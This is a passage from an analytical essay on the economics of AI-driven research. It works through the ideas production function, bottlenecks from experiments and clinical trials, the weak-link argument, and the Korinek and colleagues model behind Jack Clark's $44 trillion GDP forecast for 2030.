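Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products, because the total could mislead if researchers had spread out over more products. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or roughly 35 percent growth a year, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Crop yields grew by 1 or 2 percent a year, while research on corn and soybean seed, narrowly defined, rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009.

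One objection is that the measure counts a steady absolute gain as a decline. A plant breeder who adds two bushels an acre every year raises the yield by 2 percent when it is 100 bushels but by only 1 percent when it is 200. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP grows by constant amounts. Additive growth can explain only part of the fall in growth per researcher. If TFP roughly tripled while growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 14.

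The economy-wide figure also compares research effort with TFP, which is an imperfect measure of what research achieves. A cancer drug that gives patients five more years of life barely affects TFP, although its development counts in full as research. TFP growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as bad management or slow adoption. These problems hardly affect the chip figure, because Bloom and colleagues measured what chip researchers were trying to achieve.

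A more important difficulty for Clark is that virtual scientists could add to duplicated research. Research productivity can fall because more researchers are working on the same discoveries at the same time, as well as because the easy discoveries are gone.

### The ideas equation

The standard equation keeps these two causes apart:

dA/dt = ν R^λ A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas, so dA/dt is the flow of new ideas, and R is research input. The constant ν only sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, twice as much research produces twice as many new ideas, and with λ = 0.5 it produces about 1.4 times as many. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if the best ones have already been found. Whenever φ is below 1, maintaining the same percentage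 growth gets harder as ideas accumulate.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = ν R^λ / A^(1 − φ).

Suppose research input jumps to a permanently higher path. Growth speeds up at once, but the ideas stock then rises too, which increases the denominator and slows growth again. Growth is back at its old rate when A^(1 − φ) has risen by the same factor as R^λ. In the long run, therefore,

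A ∝ R^γ, where γ = λ / (1 − φ).

A one-off increase in research permanently raises the level of knowledge, but speeds up growth only for a while.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind Clark's $44 trillion, uses the estimates of Bloom and colleagues. It assumes no duplication, so λ is 1, and sets 1 − φ at 2.86, which makes γ about 0.35. Without AI, ideas in the paper's model grow by 1.67 percent a year and research input grows by 4.8 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second also gives about 0.35.

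Past trends determine only this ratio, so a λ of 0.5 and a 1 − φ of 1.43 would fit them equally well. The data could therefore mean that ideas are getting harder to find or that researchers are getting in each other's way.

The ratio also varies widely between fields. For chips, research effort grew by nearly 7 percent a year and transistor counts by about 35 percent, so γ is about 5. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet 10 percent more research would in the long run have produced about 60 percent more transistors. The effect of extra research depends on how fast the field's output grows as well as on how fast its research effort grows.

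### From 10 million scientists to a billion

Clark's billion virtual scientists would be a hundred for each of the 10 million human ones. If each does the work of a human scientist and nothing else holds research back, R rises a hundredfold and the long-run ideas stock rises by a factor of

100^0.35 ≈ 5.

On the working paper's no-AI path, research input would take about 96 years to grow a hundredfold, and ideas would grow fivefold in that time. Clark's virtual scientists would in effect bring forward a century of discoveries. Ten billion of them would multiply ideas by 11 instead of 5. Growth would stay high only if their number kept multiplying.

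The fivefold figure may even be too low for Clark's purposes. Korinek and colleagues measure research input in goods, and a fixed budget buys fewer researchers as wages rise. Clark counts scientists, and copies of an AI system do not become more expensive when wages rise. If research input is measured by the number of researchers, the same estimate gives γ = 0.54 and a nearly twelvefold rise.

Both answers assume that a virtual scientist comes with everything a human scientist uses, including a laboratory bench, instruments, animals and patients. Now suppose that the thinking increases a hundredfold but the experiments do not increase at all. Give each half the weight, and assume that they substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. Research input is then

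R = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/E),

where T is thinking, E is physical experiments and both start at 1. With T = 100 and E = 1,

R = 1 / (0.005 + 0.5) = 1.98.

A hundredfold increase in thinking less than doubles research input, and even infinite thinking could not push R above 2. The long-run ideas stock rises by 27 percent instead of fivefold. Thinking and experiments limit research equally at the start, but once thinking is a hundred times as plentiful, experiments account for 99 percent of the denominator.

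The table shows how quickly the gains would arrive. Each entry is the stock of ideas as a multiple of what it would have been without the extra scientists. The middle column assumes λ = 0.5 with the same γ, so duplication delays the gain without reducing it.

| Years after the jump | No bottleneck | Heavy duplication | Experiments unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
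| 10 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.27 |

The first column implies several decades of progress in a year, which is a good reason to doubt its assumption that nothing would slow research down. The last column may be too pessimistic, because it assumes no new laboratories. Doubling the number of experiments would raise research input from 1.98 to 3.92. Increasing the number of virtual scientists from a billion to ten billion, with the same laboratories, would raise it only from 1.98 to 1.998.

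The answer also depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI-driven research. At an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research input tenfold and ideas 2.2-fold in the long run. At 2, research input rises 30-fold and ideas 3.3-fold. A high elasticity means that scientists can replace some experiments with thinking, for example by simulating them or by choosing one test that replaces fifty. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough to save biologists months of laboratory work, but it could learn to do so only because biologists had determined a great many shapes by experiment.

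Computing capacity is another limit, as Clark himself mentioned. In the physics test he described in Bangkok, GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost about $2.33 each. If a billion virtual scientists each did one such calculation a day, that would cost about $850 billion a year. AI research costs more because it involves running experiments. An average attempt at one of TasteVal's tasks cost $282. If each attempt takes five days, a billion virtual scientists working all year would cost about $20 trillion, or two-thirds of US output. Prices will change, but thinking will probably still cost less than running experiments.

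### A thousand copies of one scientist

Clark asked his audience what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously". A thousand copies of him would read a lot, but they would probably have fewer new ideas than a thousand different people.

An analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord gives some evidence on how well copies divide up work. It looked at "swarms", groups of AI agents that work on a task together, and Clark summarised it in his newsletter two issues before the lecture. Four agents needed about twice as much computation in total as one agent to reach the same result, so they could finish in about half the time. Ord estimated that ten times as many agents achieve three to five times as much, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. He found this similar to how human teams scale, and had hoped for a lower value because that would make an intelligence explosion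 less likely.

If Ord's figure holds for research, copies would be less effective than the working paper's λ of 1 implies. Suppose λ is 1 for human researchers, meaning they don't duplicate each other's work, but 0.5 for virtual ones. A hundredfold increase in virtual scientists would then increase research only tenfold, and the long-run gain would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold.

Ord measured how quickly agents finish a given task, but a field also needs variety. Copies of one model have read the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes. In statistics, the average of n judgements whose errors have a correlation of ρ is worth

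n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent scientists. A research manager can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions, data or starting assumptions, as OpenAI did by setting agents to work on both sides of the Navier–Stokes problem. Copies also have an advantage over people, because what one of them discovers can reach all the others almost immediately.

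Quality is a different problem from variety. In a simple model that counts only research input, enough mediocre researchers always add up to a great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Running more copies of an AI adds researchers, as population growth does, but doesn't help with tasks that no copy can do. Choosing a good problem may be one of these tasks, since models showed little sign of doing it well on the benchmarks that came closest to testing it.

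Clark's multiplication thus works best in fields such as mathematics, where copies can try many approaches and a computer can quickly check which succeeded. A billion copies may be no better than a thousand in a field that needs one unusual person to ask a question nobody else would ask.

### When growth becomes explosive

So far, the virtual scientists have been treated as a one-time addition from outside. Clark also hoped for an "explosive effect on innovation", which requires new ideas to lead to more research, which then produces more ideas.

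Suppose that every 1 percent rise in the ideas stock raises research input by k percent. Then R is proportional to A^k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + λk).

Growth accelerates without limit if the exponent is above 1, which requires k to be greater than 1/γ. With a γ of 0.35, k must exceed 2.86. If research gets a fixed share of output, and output rises in step with ideas, k is only 1, so the economy as a whole falls well short. In a field like chips, where γ is about 5, k only has to exceed 0.2. AI software may be such a field. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more virtual researchers, so if software becomes twice as efficient and AI does all the research, research input could also double.

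Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of sectors in which progress in one helps research in others. They describe two loops. In the technological loop, better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

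The simulation supports Clark's intuition that automating one kind of research could transform the rest, but it assumes full automation of software research, which even Clark did not expect until 2027. Trammell and Korinek's survey of the field is more guarded. They conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it unless production is automated too.

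The loops can also break if they continue to need human labour, computing power or data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers this possibility and notes that a growing economy could ease the shortage by paying for more computers and data collection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. A company that automates all its researchers still has to divide its chips between running those researchers and running their experiments.

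### The weak-link argument

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the finding on scarcer ideas, is also a leading sceptic of a fast explosion. He observes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects this to Jones's favourite illustration, the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal, one of the shuttle's millions of parts, failed in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it.

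Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, output rises by a factor of only

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of US output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If machines became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of output, output would rise by 50 percent, or by 18 percent with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. But with an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple. The small gains depend on the assumption that plentiful tasks cannot easily replace scarce ones.

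Automation is still important. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year. Growth comes from moving more and more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Their model also automates the production of ideas, so automation leads to ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates very slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and output becomes infinite around 2060.

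Some of the historical data behind these projections is shaky. Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks industries had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also describe the numbers as preliminary.

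The more basic objection is that past automation may be a poor guide to AI. Each earlier machine did a few tasks, whereas a general-purpose system could take over many at once. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, makes this argument in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

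The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, growth can explode if machines take over enough tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's model reaches infinite output once the last weak link is gone. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, which is slow. Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, also wrote the working paper with Jones and others. That paper leaves out the loops that could make growth explode, so it probably understates what AI research would add.

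They differ on how soon machines will do the work that people still do, and Clark's argument depends on the same question. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A virtual scientist that could make those decisions well would remove a weak link that has existed as long as computers have, though it would still need somewhere to test the hypothesis.

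### Clinical trials

Clark accepted that the need for experiments could slow science. He said in Bangkok that the world already has too few laboratories and scientific instruments, and that "an avalanche of new proposed drugs is of little use" if companies can test only a handful. The delay is easiest to measure in medicine. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and two data companies, tracked thousands of drug programmes.

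| Stage | Drugs that move on | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase II, first evidence of benefit | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase III, large trials | 58% | 3.3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 91% | 1.3 years |
| All stages | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

About eight of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach patients. At the average pace, a drug that entered its first trial in the week of Clark's lecture would be approved in the spring of 2037.

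Virtual scientists would mostly speed up the work before clinical trials. If finding and preparing a candidate drug takes five years and AI cuts that to zero, the total falls from 15.5 years to 10.5. A hundred times as many candidates would not produce a hundred times as many medicines, because each trial needs patients, doctors and hospitals.

Better drug candidates would help more than extra ones. Most drugs fail in Phase II, usually because they do not work well enough. If AI could double the success rate at that stage, twice as many drugs would reach patients for the same number of Phase I trials, provided there was enough Phase III capacity to test them. The early evidence is mixed. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase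 II, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is close to the historical average, but ten molecules are far too few to settle the matter.

Trials can go much faster when governments and companies want them to. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so designing it faster could have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. The company overlapped stages that normally follow one another, about 30,000 people volunteered for the final trial, and the government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

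Even that pace depended on the disease. Covid-19 was spreading so quickly that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccine worked. Alzheimer's disease progresses over years, so testing whether a drug slows it over 18 months takes at least 18 months.

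## The economic model behind the $44 trillion

Clark's $44 trillion comes from a model in which AI mostly does office work. Drug trials and physics experiments are a very small part of it, and faster discovery adds less than 1 percent to output by 2030. Korinek and colleagues published the model in September 2026, alongside Anthropic's interactive web page *What will our economic future look like?* The page credits Clark with providing "direction throughout", so in Bangkok he was citing his own institute's work.

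The $44 trillion forecast comes from 44 equations that a computer solves for each month up to 2030. Five economists chose the equations and the assumptions about AI that go into them, and Claude helped with the research and writing. In *IMF&World Bank* (2026), the Thai news agency InfoQuest (อินโฟเควสท์) incorrectly attributed the figure to an internal AI model.

### Tasks, workers and machines

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as the review of one contract. Either a worker or capital performs each instance, depending on which is cheaper. Capital means everything from buildings to software and computer chips. In 2024, the base year, 60 percent of spending goes to labour and 40 percent to capital.

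Anthropic uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe her patients, but it can help her draft discharge instructions. This is augmentation, because she still does the work, only faster. AI may also chart a patient's vital signs without her. This is automation, because capital performs an instance of a task that she used to perform. She may also get new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first.

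Tasks substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. At that value, if y is the amount done of each instance and ω is its share of spending in 2024, total output is

Y = 1 / Σ (ω² / y).

Suppose there are only two tasks, each with half the spending and y = 0.5, so that output is 1. If AI doubles how much of the first task gets done, output rises to 1 / (0.25/1 + 0.25/0.5) = 1.33. If AI makes the first task unlimited, output only doubles, because the second task is still scarce. The lack of extra laboratories limited the virtual scientists in the same way.

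The elasticity also determines how customers respond to lower prices. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing a contract by 55 percent and nothing else changes, customers order about 50 percent more reviews but spend a third less on them in total. As AI makes a kind of work cheaper, that work's share of the economy shrinks.

The value of 0.5 comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Jones and Tonetti preferred a lower value. The disagreement matters less than one might expect, for reasons explained below.

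The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62.4 percent of employment. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not directly affect in the model, though the number of these jobs changes with the rest of the economy.

### Five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of five numbers.

- **m** is the share of work that AI affects. The model weights work by what employers paid for it in 2024, so an hour of a surgeon's time counts for more than an hour of a clerk's.
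- **d** is the share of the instances of that work in which people actually use AI.
- **a** is the productivity gain on each of those instances, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.80 means e^0.80 = 2.2 times the productivity, or a cost reduction of 55 percent.
- **ψ** (psi) is the share of AI-performed instances that AI does outright. In the rest, it helps a worker.
- **ρ** (rho) is the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work automated.

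Multiplying m by d gives AI's share of all the work that people did in 2024.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Evidence for the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Use of Claude at work, by occupation |
| d | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Census Bureau surveys of firms |
| a | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Field trials and leading firms |
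| ψ | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | How people use Claude |
| ρ | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | American history since 1947 |
| m × d | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% | |

The three values of *a* for mid-2026 are for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, in that order. AI did the same amount of work in mid-2026 in all three scenarios, but how much it helped differs.

The evidence for m covers only one company's product. Researchers at Anthropic scored each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks that people often use Claude for, giving a task half weight if Claude only assists. The average was 22 percent in cognitive occupations, 1 percent in the others and 14 percent overall. These figures are probably too low for mid-2026, since the data are from late 2025 and the measure counts tasks that people rarely do with Claude as zero.

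The starting value of d is closer to a guess, because nobody has counted the instances directly. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent if larger employers are given more weight. But a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI for a few emails a week, so Korinek and colleagues lowered the figure to 10 percent.

For a, trials at companies suggest a productivity gain of 35 to 57 percent on the work AI affects. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude was far higher, at 1.6 in logs, or nearly five times the productivity. The extreme scenario uses 0.80, half that log value, so even it assumes a smaller gain than one existing estimate of what AI can already do. But the estimate from conversations covers work that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably work it does well.

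About half of the conversations on Claude's chat site look like automation, as does about three quarters of the use by developers who connect Claude to their own programs. An automation share of 0.50 therefore describes a world where people mostly use chatbots, and 0.90 one where they mostly use agents. The historical evidence on ρ is less favourable to the extreme scenario, which assumes that no new tasks for people appear. New tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

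The 2030 values are assumptions. The values for m range from the low end to near the high end of published ratings of what language models could feasibly do. The values for d assume slower adoption than the recent spread of chatbots suggests, because earlier technologies took much longer to reach most of the places where they were useful.

### The path to 2030

Both m and d follow S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then fast, then level off at a ceiling. The ceiling for m is 62.4 percent, which is all cognitive work, and the ceiling for d is 100 percent. The next table shows AI's share of all work at the start of each year, calculated with the paper's formula for these curves. The paper gives only the values for 2030.

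| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, more than 40 percent of the work AI does in January 2030 is work it took on during 2029. In early 2027, the scenarios differ by only about one percentage point of the economy's work. A year later, AI does nearly twice as much work in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one.

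### From 30 percent of the work to 13 percent more productivity

In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all work by 2030 and people use it for 60 percent of that work, so it performs 30 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.6). Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* rounds this up to nearly a third. Since AI affects only cognitive work, it would be doing almost half of all cognitive work.

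The next step is to turn this into a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists have a rule for this, called Hulten's theorem. The productivity of the whole economy rises by the cost saving on each piece of work, multiplied by that work's share of total spending. People's work accounts for 60 percent of spending and AI does 30 percent of that, with a saving of 0.80 in logs:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144,

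which is a rise of 15.5 percent.

This is only a first approximation, because the share of spending does not stay the same. As AI makes its part of the work cheaper, customers spend less on it, and further savings there count for less. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exact formula at 2024 prices is simple enough to work by hand. AI's part of the work is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 of spending and now costs e^−0.80 = 0.449 of what it did, so productivity is multiplied by

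1 / (0.82 + 0.18 × √0.449)² = 1.130.

The small contribution from new ideas adds another 0.4 points, which gives the 13.4 percent in the paper.

This calculation does not include the automation share. In the model, the saving per contract and the gain in TFP are the same whether a lawyer reviews a contract with AI's help or an AI system reviews it alone. Automation and augmentation differ in their effect on the amount of capital the economy uses.

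### The extra capital

A 13.4 percent rise in productivity accounts for only part of the 32.4 percent rise in GDP. Most of the rest comes from a much larger capital stock.

Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year for work that AI can automate. With a saving of 0.80 in logs, capital can do the same work for about $45,000 a year. The model's no-AI rental rate for capital is 11.5 percent a year, which covers wear and tear and the owner's return, so $45,000 a year rents about $390,000 of capital. In the model, automating a job therefore requires a large investment and frees the worker to produce something else, which also needs capital. Augmentation also raises output, but it keeps the worker in her job instead of replacing her with a machine.

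In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56.3 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Its effect on GDP depends on capital's share of income, which rises from 40 to 54.8 percent and averages about 47. Against this, fewer people are working, because unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8. In logs, the contributions are roughly:

| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
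| Productivity | ln 1.134 | 0.126 |
| Capital | 0.474 × ln 1.563 | 0.212 |
| Employment | 0.526 × ln (88.1 / 96.2) | −0.046 |
| Total | | 0.291 |

A total of 0.291 is a rise of about 34 percent, close to the full model's 32.4 percent. The two differ because average shares are an approximation and because some people keep working in occupations that no longer need them as much. Capital contributes well over half of the total, so the $44 trillion is not simply a measure of how clever AI will be. More of it comes from building things than from the productivity gain itself.

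### A check with workers who can move freely

The full model follows workers month by month as they lose jobs, search and find new ones, which makes it hard to check by hand. But Korinek and colleagues also give an exact solution for a simpler economy, in which workers move freely between the two groups of occupations and everyone earns the same wage. They do not report this solution's result for the extreme scenario, so the following is a new calculation from their equations, leaving out the ideas channel.

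First, automation releases cognitive workers, and the other occupations take them on. The log increase in employment in those other occupations is

ℓ = −ln(1 − 0.30 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.670)) = 0.328,

where 0.10 is the share of AI's work that is augmented and 0.670 is √0.449 again.

Second, the labour share of income depends on x, the log rise in the rental rate of capital:

s = 1 − (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 × 0.670) × e^(x/2) = 1 − 0.509 × e^(x/2).

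The 0.27 is the 30 percent of work that AI performs times the 90 percent of this that it automates.

Third, the log gap between GDP and the no-AI path is

y = ln(s / 0.6) + 2ℓ.

Finally, the capital that firms want must equal the capital that investors supply. The model assumes that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate, so

3x = ln((1 − s) / 0.4) + y − x.

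Only x = 0.171 solves all of these equations together. The labour share is then 44.6 percent and y is 0.360, which puts GDP 43 percent above the no-AI path. Including ideas would raise the GDP gain to about 44 percent.

The reported 32.4 percent is lower because displaced workers do not find new jobs at once. Changing occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time, and in the extreme scenario it is especially hard for cognitive workers. Even if wages in cognitive occupations fell fast enough to keep everyone employed, GDP would be only 36.6 percent above the no-AI path, because many people would still be doing work that is no longer worth much. In the main version of the model, cognitive wages fall more slowly, closing half of the gap to the full-employment level each year. Firms lay people off in the meantime, which reduces the gain to 32.4 percent. If wages adjusted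 much more slowly, the gain would be 29.2 percent.

Slow adjustment thus costs about $4 trillion a year, which is more than a tenth of GDP on the no-AI path. A little over half of that loss comes from people being out of work. Most of the rest comes from lower investment, because firms have less use for new machines when fewer people are working.

### Which inputs matter most

The simpler economy also shows how much each input contributes. The next table, again a new calculation, starts from the extreme scenario and changes one input at a time to its value in the substantial scenario.

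| Change | GDP above the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| AI affects 30% of work instead of 50% | 23% |
| People use AI in 40% of those instances instead of 60% | 26% |
| One new human task appears for every four automated | 34% |
| The gain per instance is 0.45 instead of 0.80 | 35% |
| AI automates 75% of its work instead of 90% | 39% |

In the model, GDP depends far more on how much work AI does than on how productive it makes that work. With a gain of 0.45, AI makes each piece of work 1.6 times as productive instead of 2.2 times, but most of the rise in GDP remains because taking over a task at a moderate saving still frees a worker and attracts capital. If people use AI less widely, the economy loses the saving, the freed labor and the capital.

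The doubts about adoption that Clark expressed to NPR therefore concern one of the two inputs that matter most. If adoption falls short by only as much as in the third row of the table, almost 40 percent of the gain disappears, however capable the models become.

The elasticity between tasks has a surprisingly small effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the 43 percent figure to 42 percent, and raising it to 0.75 increases the figure to 46 percent. The elasticity had a far larger effect when Jones and Tonetti assumed infinitely productive machines, and when thinking increased a hundredfold while the number of laboratories stayed fixed. Bottlenecks become severe when one part of the economy is vastly more productive than the rest. In the extreme scenario, AI is only 2.2 times as productive as people at the work it does, so the scarce tasks hold the economy back much less.

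### From percentages to dollars

Anthropic converts the model's percentages into dollars at 2025 prices. Without AI, the model's labour force grows by 0.33 percent a year and output per worker by 1.67 percent, so GDP grows by 2 percent a year and reaches $33.5 trillion at the start of 2030. Multiplying that by 1.324 gives $44.4 trillion.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
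|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

These figures are annual rates of output in January 2030, not totals for the calendar year, and they exclude inflation. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, official headline GDP, which includes inflation, would be nearly $37 trillion in January 2030 even without AI, and about $48.5 trillion in the extreme scenario. Comparing headline GDP with Clark's $44 trillion will make the forecast look more successful than it is.

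Some press reports and the paper give different percentages for the same $44 trillion because they use different baselines. 财联社 and อินโฟเควสท์ both reported that AI could raise American output by nearly 50 percent, comparing the figure with current GDP, which Reuters gave as "just over $30 trillion". The paper compares it with what GDP would be in 2030 without AI. Axios used the same baseline in September when it reported an economy 32 percent larger.

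| Starting point | GDP there | Rise to $44.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The no-AI path at the start of 2030 | $33.5 trillion | 32% |
| The model's economy in mid-2026 | $31.7 trillion | 40% |
| "Just over $30 trillion", taken as $30 trillion | $30 trillion | 48% |

In the paper, GDP rises by 40 percent from mid-2026, which implies a starting level of $31.7 trillion. The press figure is too high even as a comparison with the present, because it depends on rounding current GDP down. It also includes growth that would happen without AI. Nearly $2 trillion of the roughly $12.7 trillion gained after mid-2026 is ordinary growth, so the 32 percent figure is the right one for the effect of AI.

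The growth rate of 15.4 percent covers only the 12 months before January 2030. Over the three and a half years from mid-2026, growth averages a little under 10 percent a year, and half of the dollar increase in GDP comes in the last 12 months. If the economy grew by 15.4 percent a year throughout, GDP would reach about $54 trillion instead of $44 trillion.

Anthropic adds that growth of 15 percent would double the economy every 4.5 years. The arithmetic is right, but the economy does not double in the scenario. Doubling would require growth to stay at its final rate into the mid-2030s, and Korinek and colleagues chose to end the scenario in 2030, mainly because their model leaves out advances in robotics.

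Even in the substantial scenario, the final growth rate would be 5.4 percent, higher than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

### Who supplies the capital

Apart from the five inputs, GDP in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how much new capital investors supply when capital becomes more profitable. The elasticity of capital supply measures this as the percentage by which the capital stock rises for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and also report results for three other values.

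| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 41 | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Extreme: capital above the no-AI path | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Extreme: net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |

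The last column describes a small country that can borrow as much as it likes from the rest of the world without affecting interest rates. The United States is too large for that. (The 43.3 percent in this column happens to match the result of the check with freely moving workers, but here workers still have trouble changing jobs.)

An elasticity of 6 comes from research on how much wealth households hold in the long run. Korinek and colleagues halved it to 3, because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply and because households take decades to adjust. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

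The assumption looks more demanding in dollars. The model's economy starts with capital worth about three and a half times annual output. By the model's equations, that stock would grow from about $111 trillion in mid-2026 to $182 trillion at the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, compared with $117 trillion without AI. Investors would have to add $71 trillion in three and a half years, which is more than half of everything the country would produce in that time, not counting the replacement of capital that wears out. Without AI, that share would be about 7 percent.

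The argument about computing equipment applies to only part of the capital. About $39 trillion of it would be used for automated work in 2030, and that part could plausibly be mostly chips and data centres. The remaining $143 trillion includes factories, houses and power lines, which take longer to build than data centres. Yet it would also have to grow far faster than usual, to equip the workers who change occupations and to keep up with a larger economy.

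The model allows foreign investors to provide some of the money but doesn't specify how much. Unless they provided most of it, Americans would have to cut their consumption sharply during the fastest boom in their history. Even at an elasticity of 1, the lowest value in the table, investors would have to put more than a third of output into new capital.

The results for an elasticity of 1 are therefore a better guide than the headline figure to what the extreme scenario's own assumptions about AI would produce by 2030, though they may still be too high. At that elasticity, GDP would be about $41 trillion, 21 percent more than without AI. The shortage of capital would have removed a third of the headline gain.

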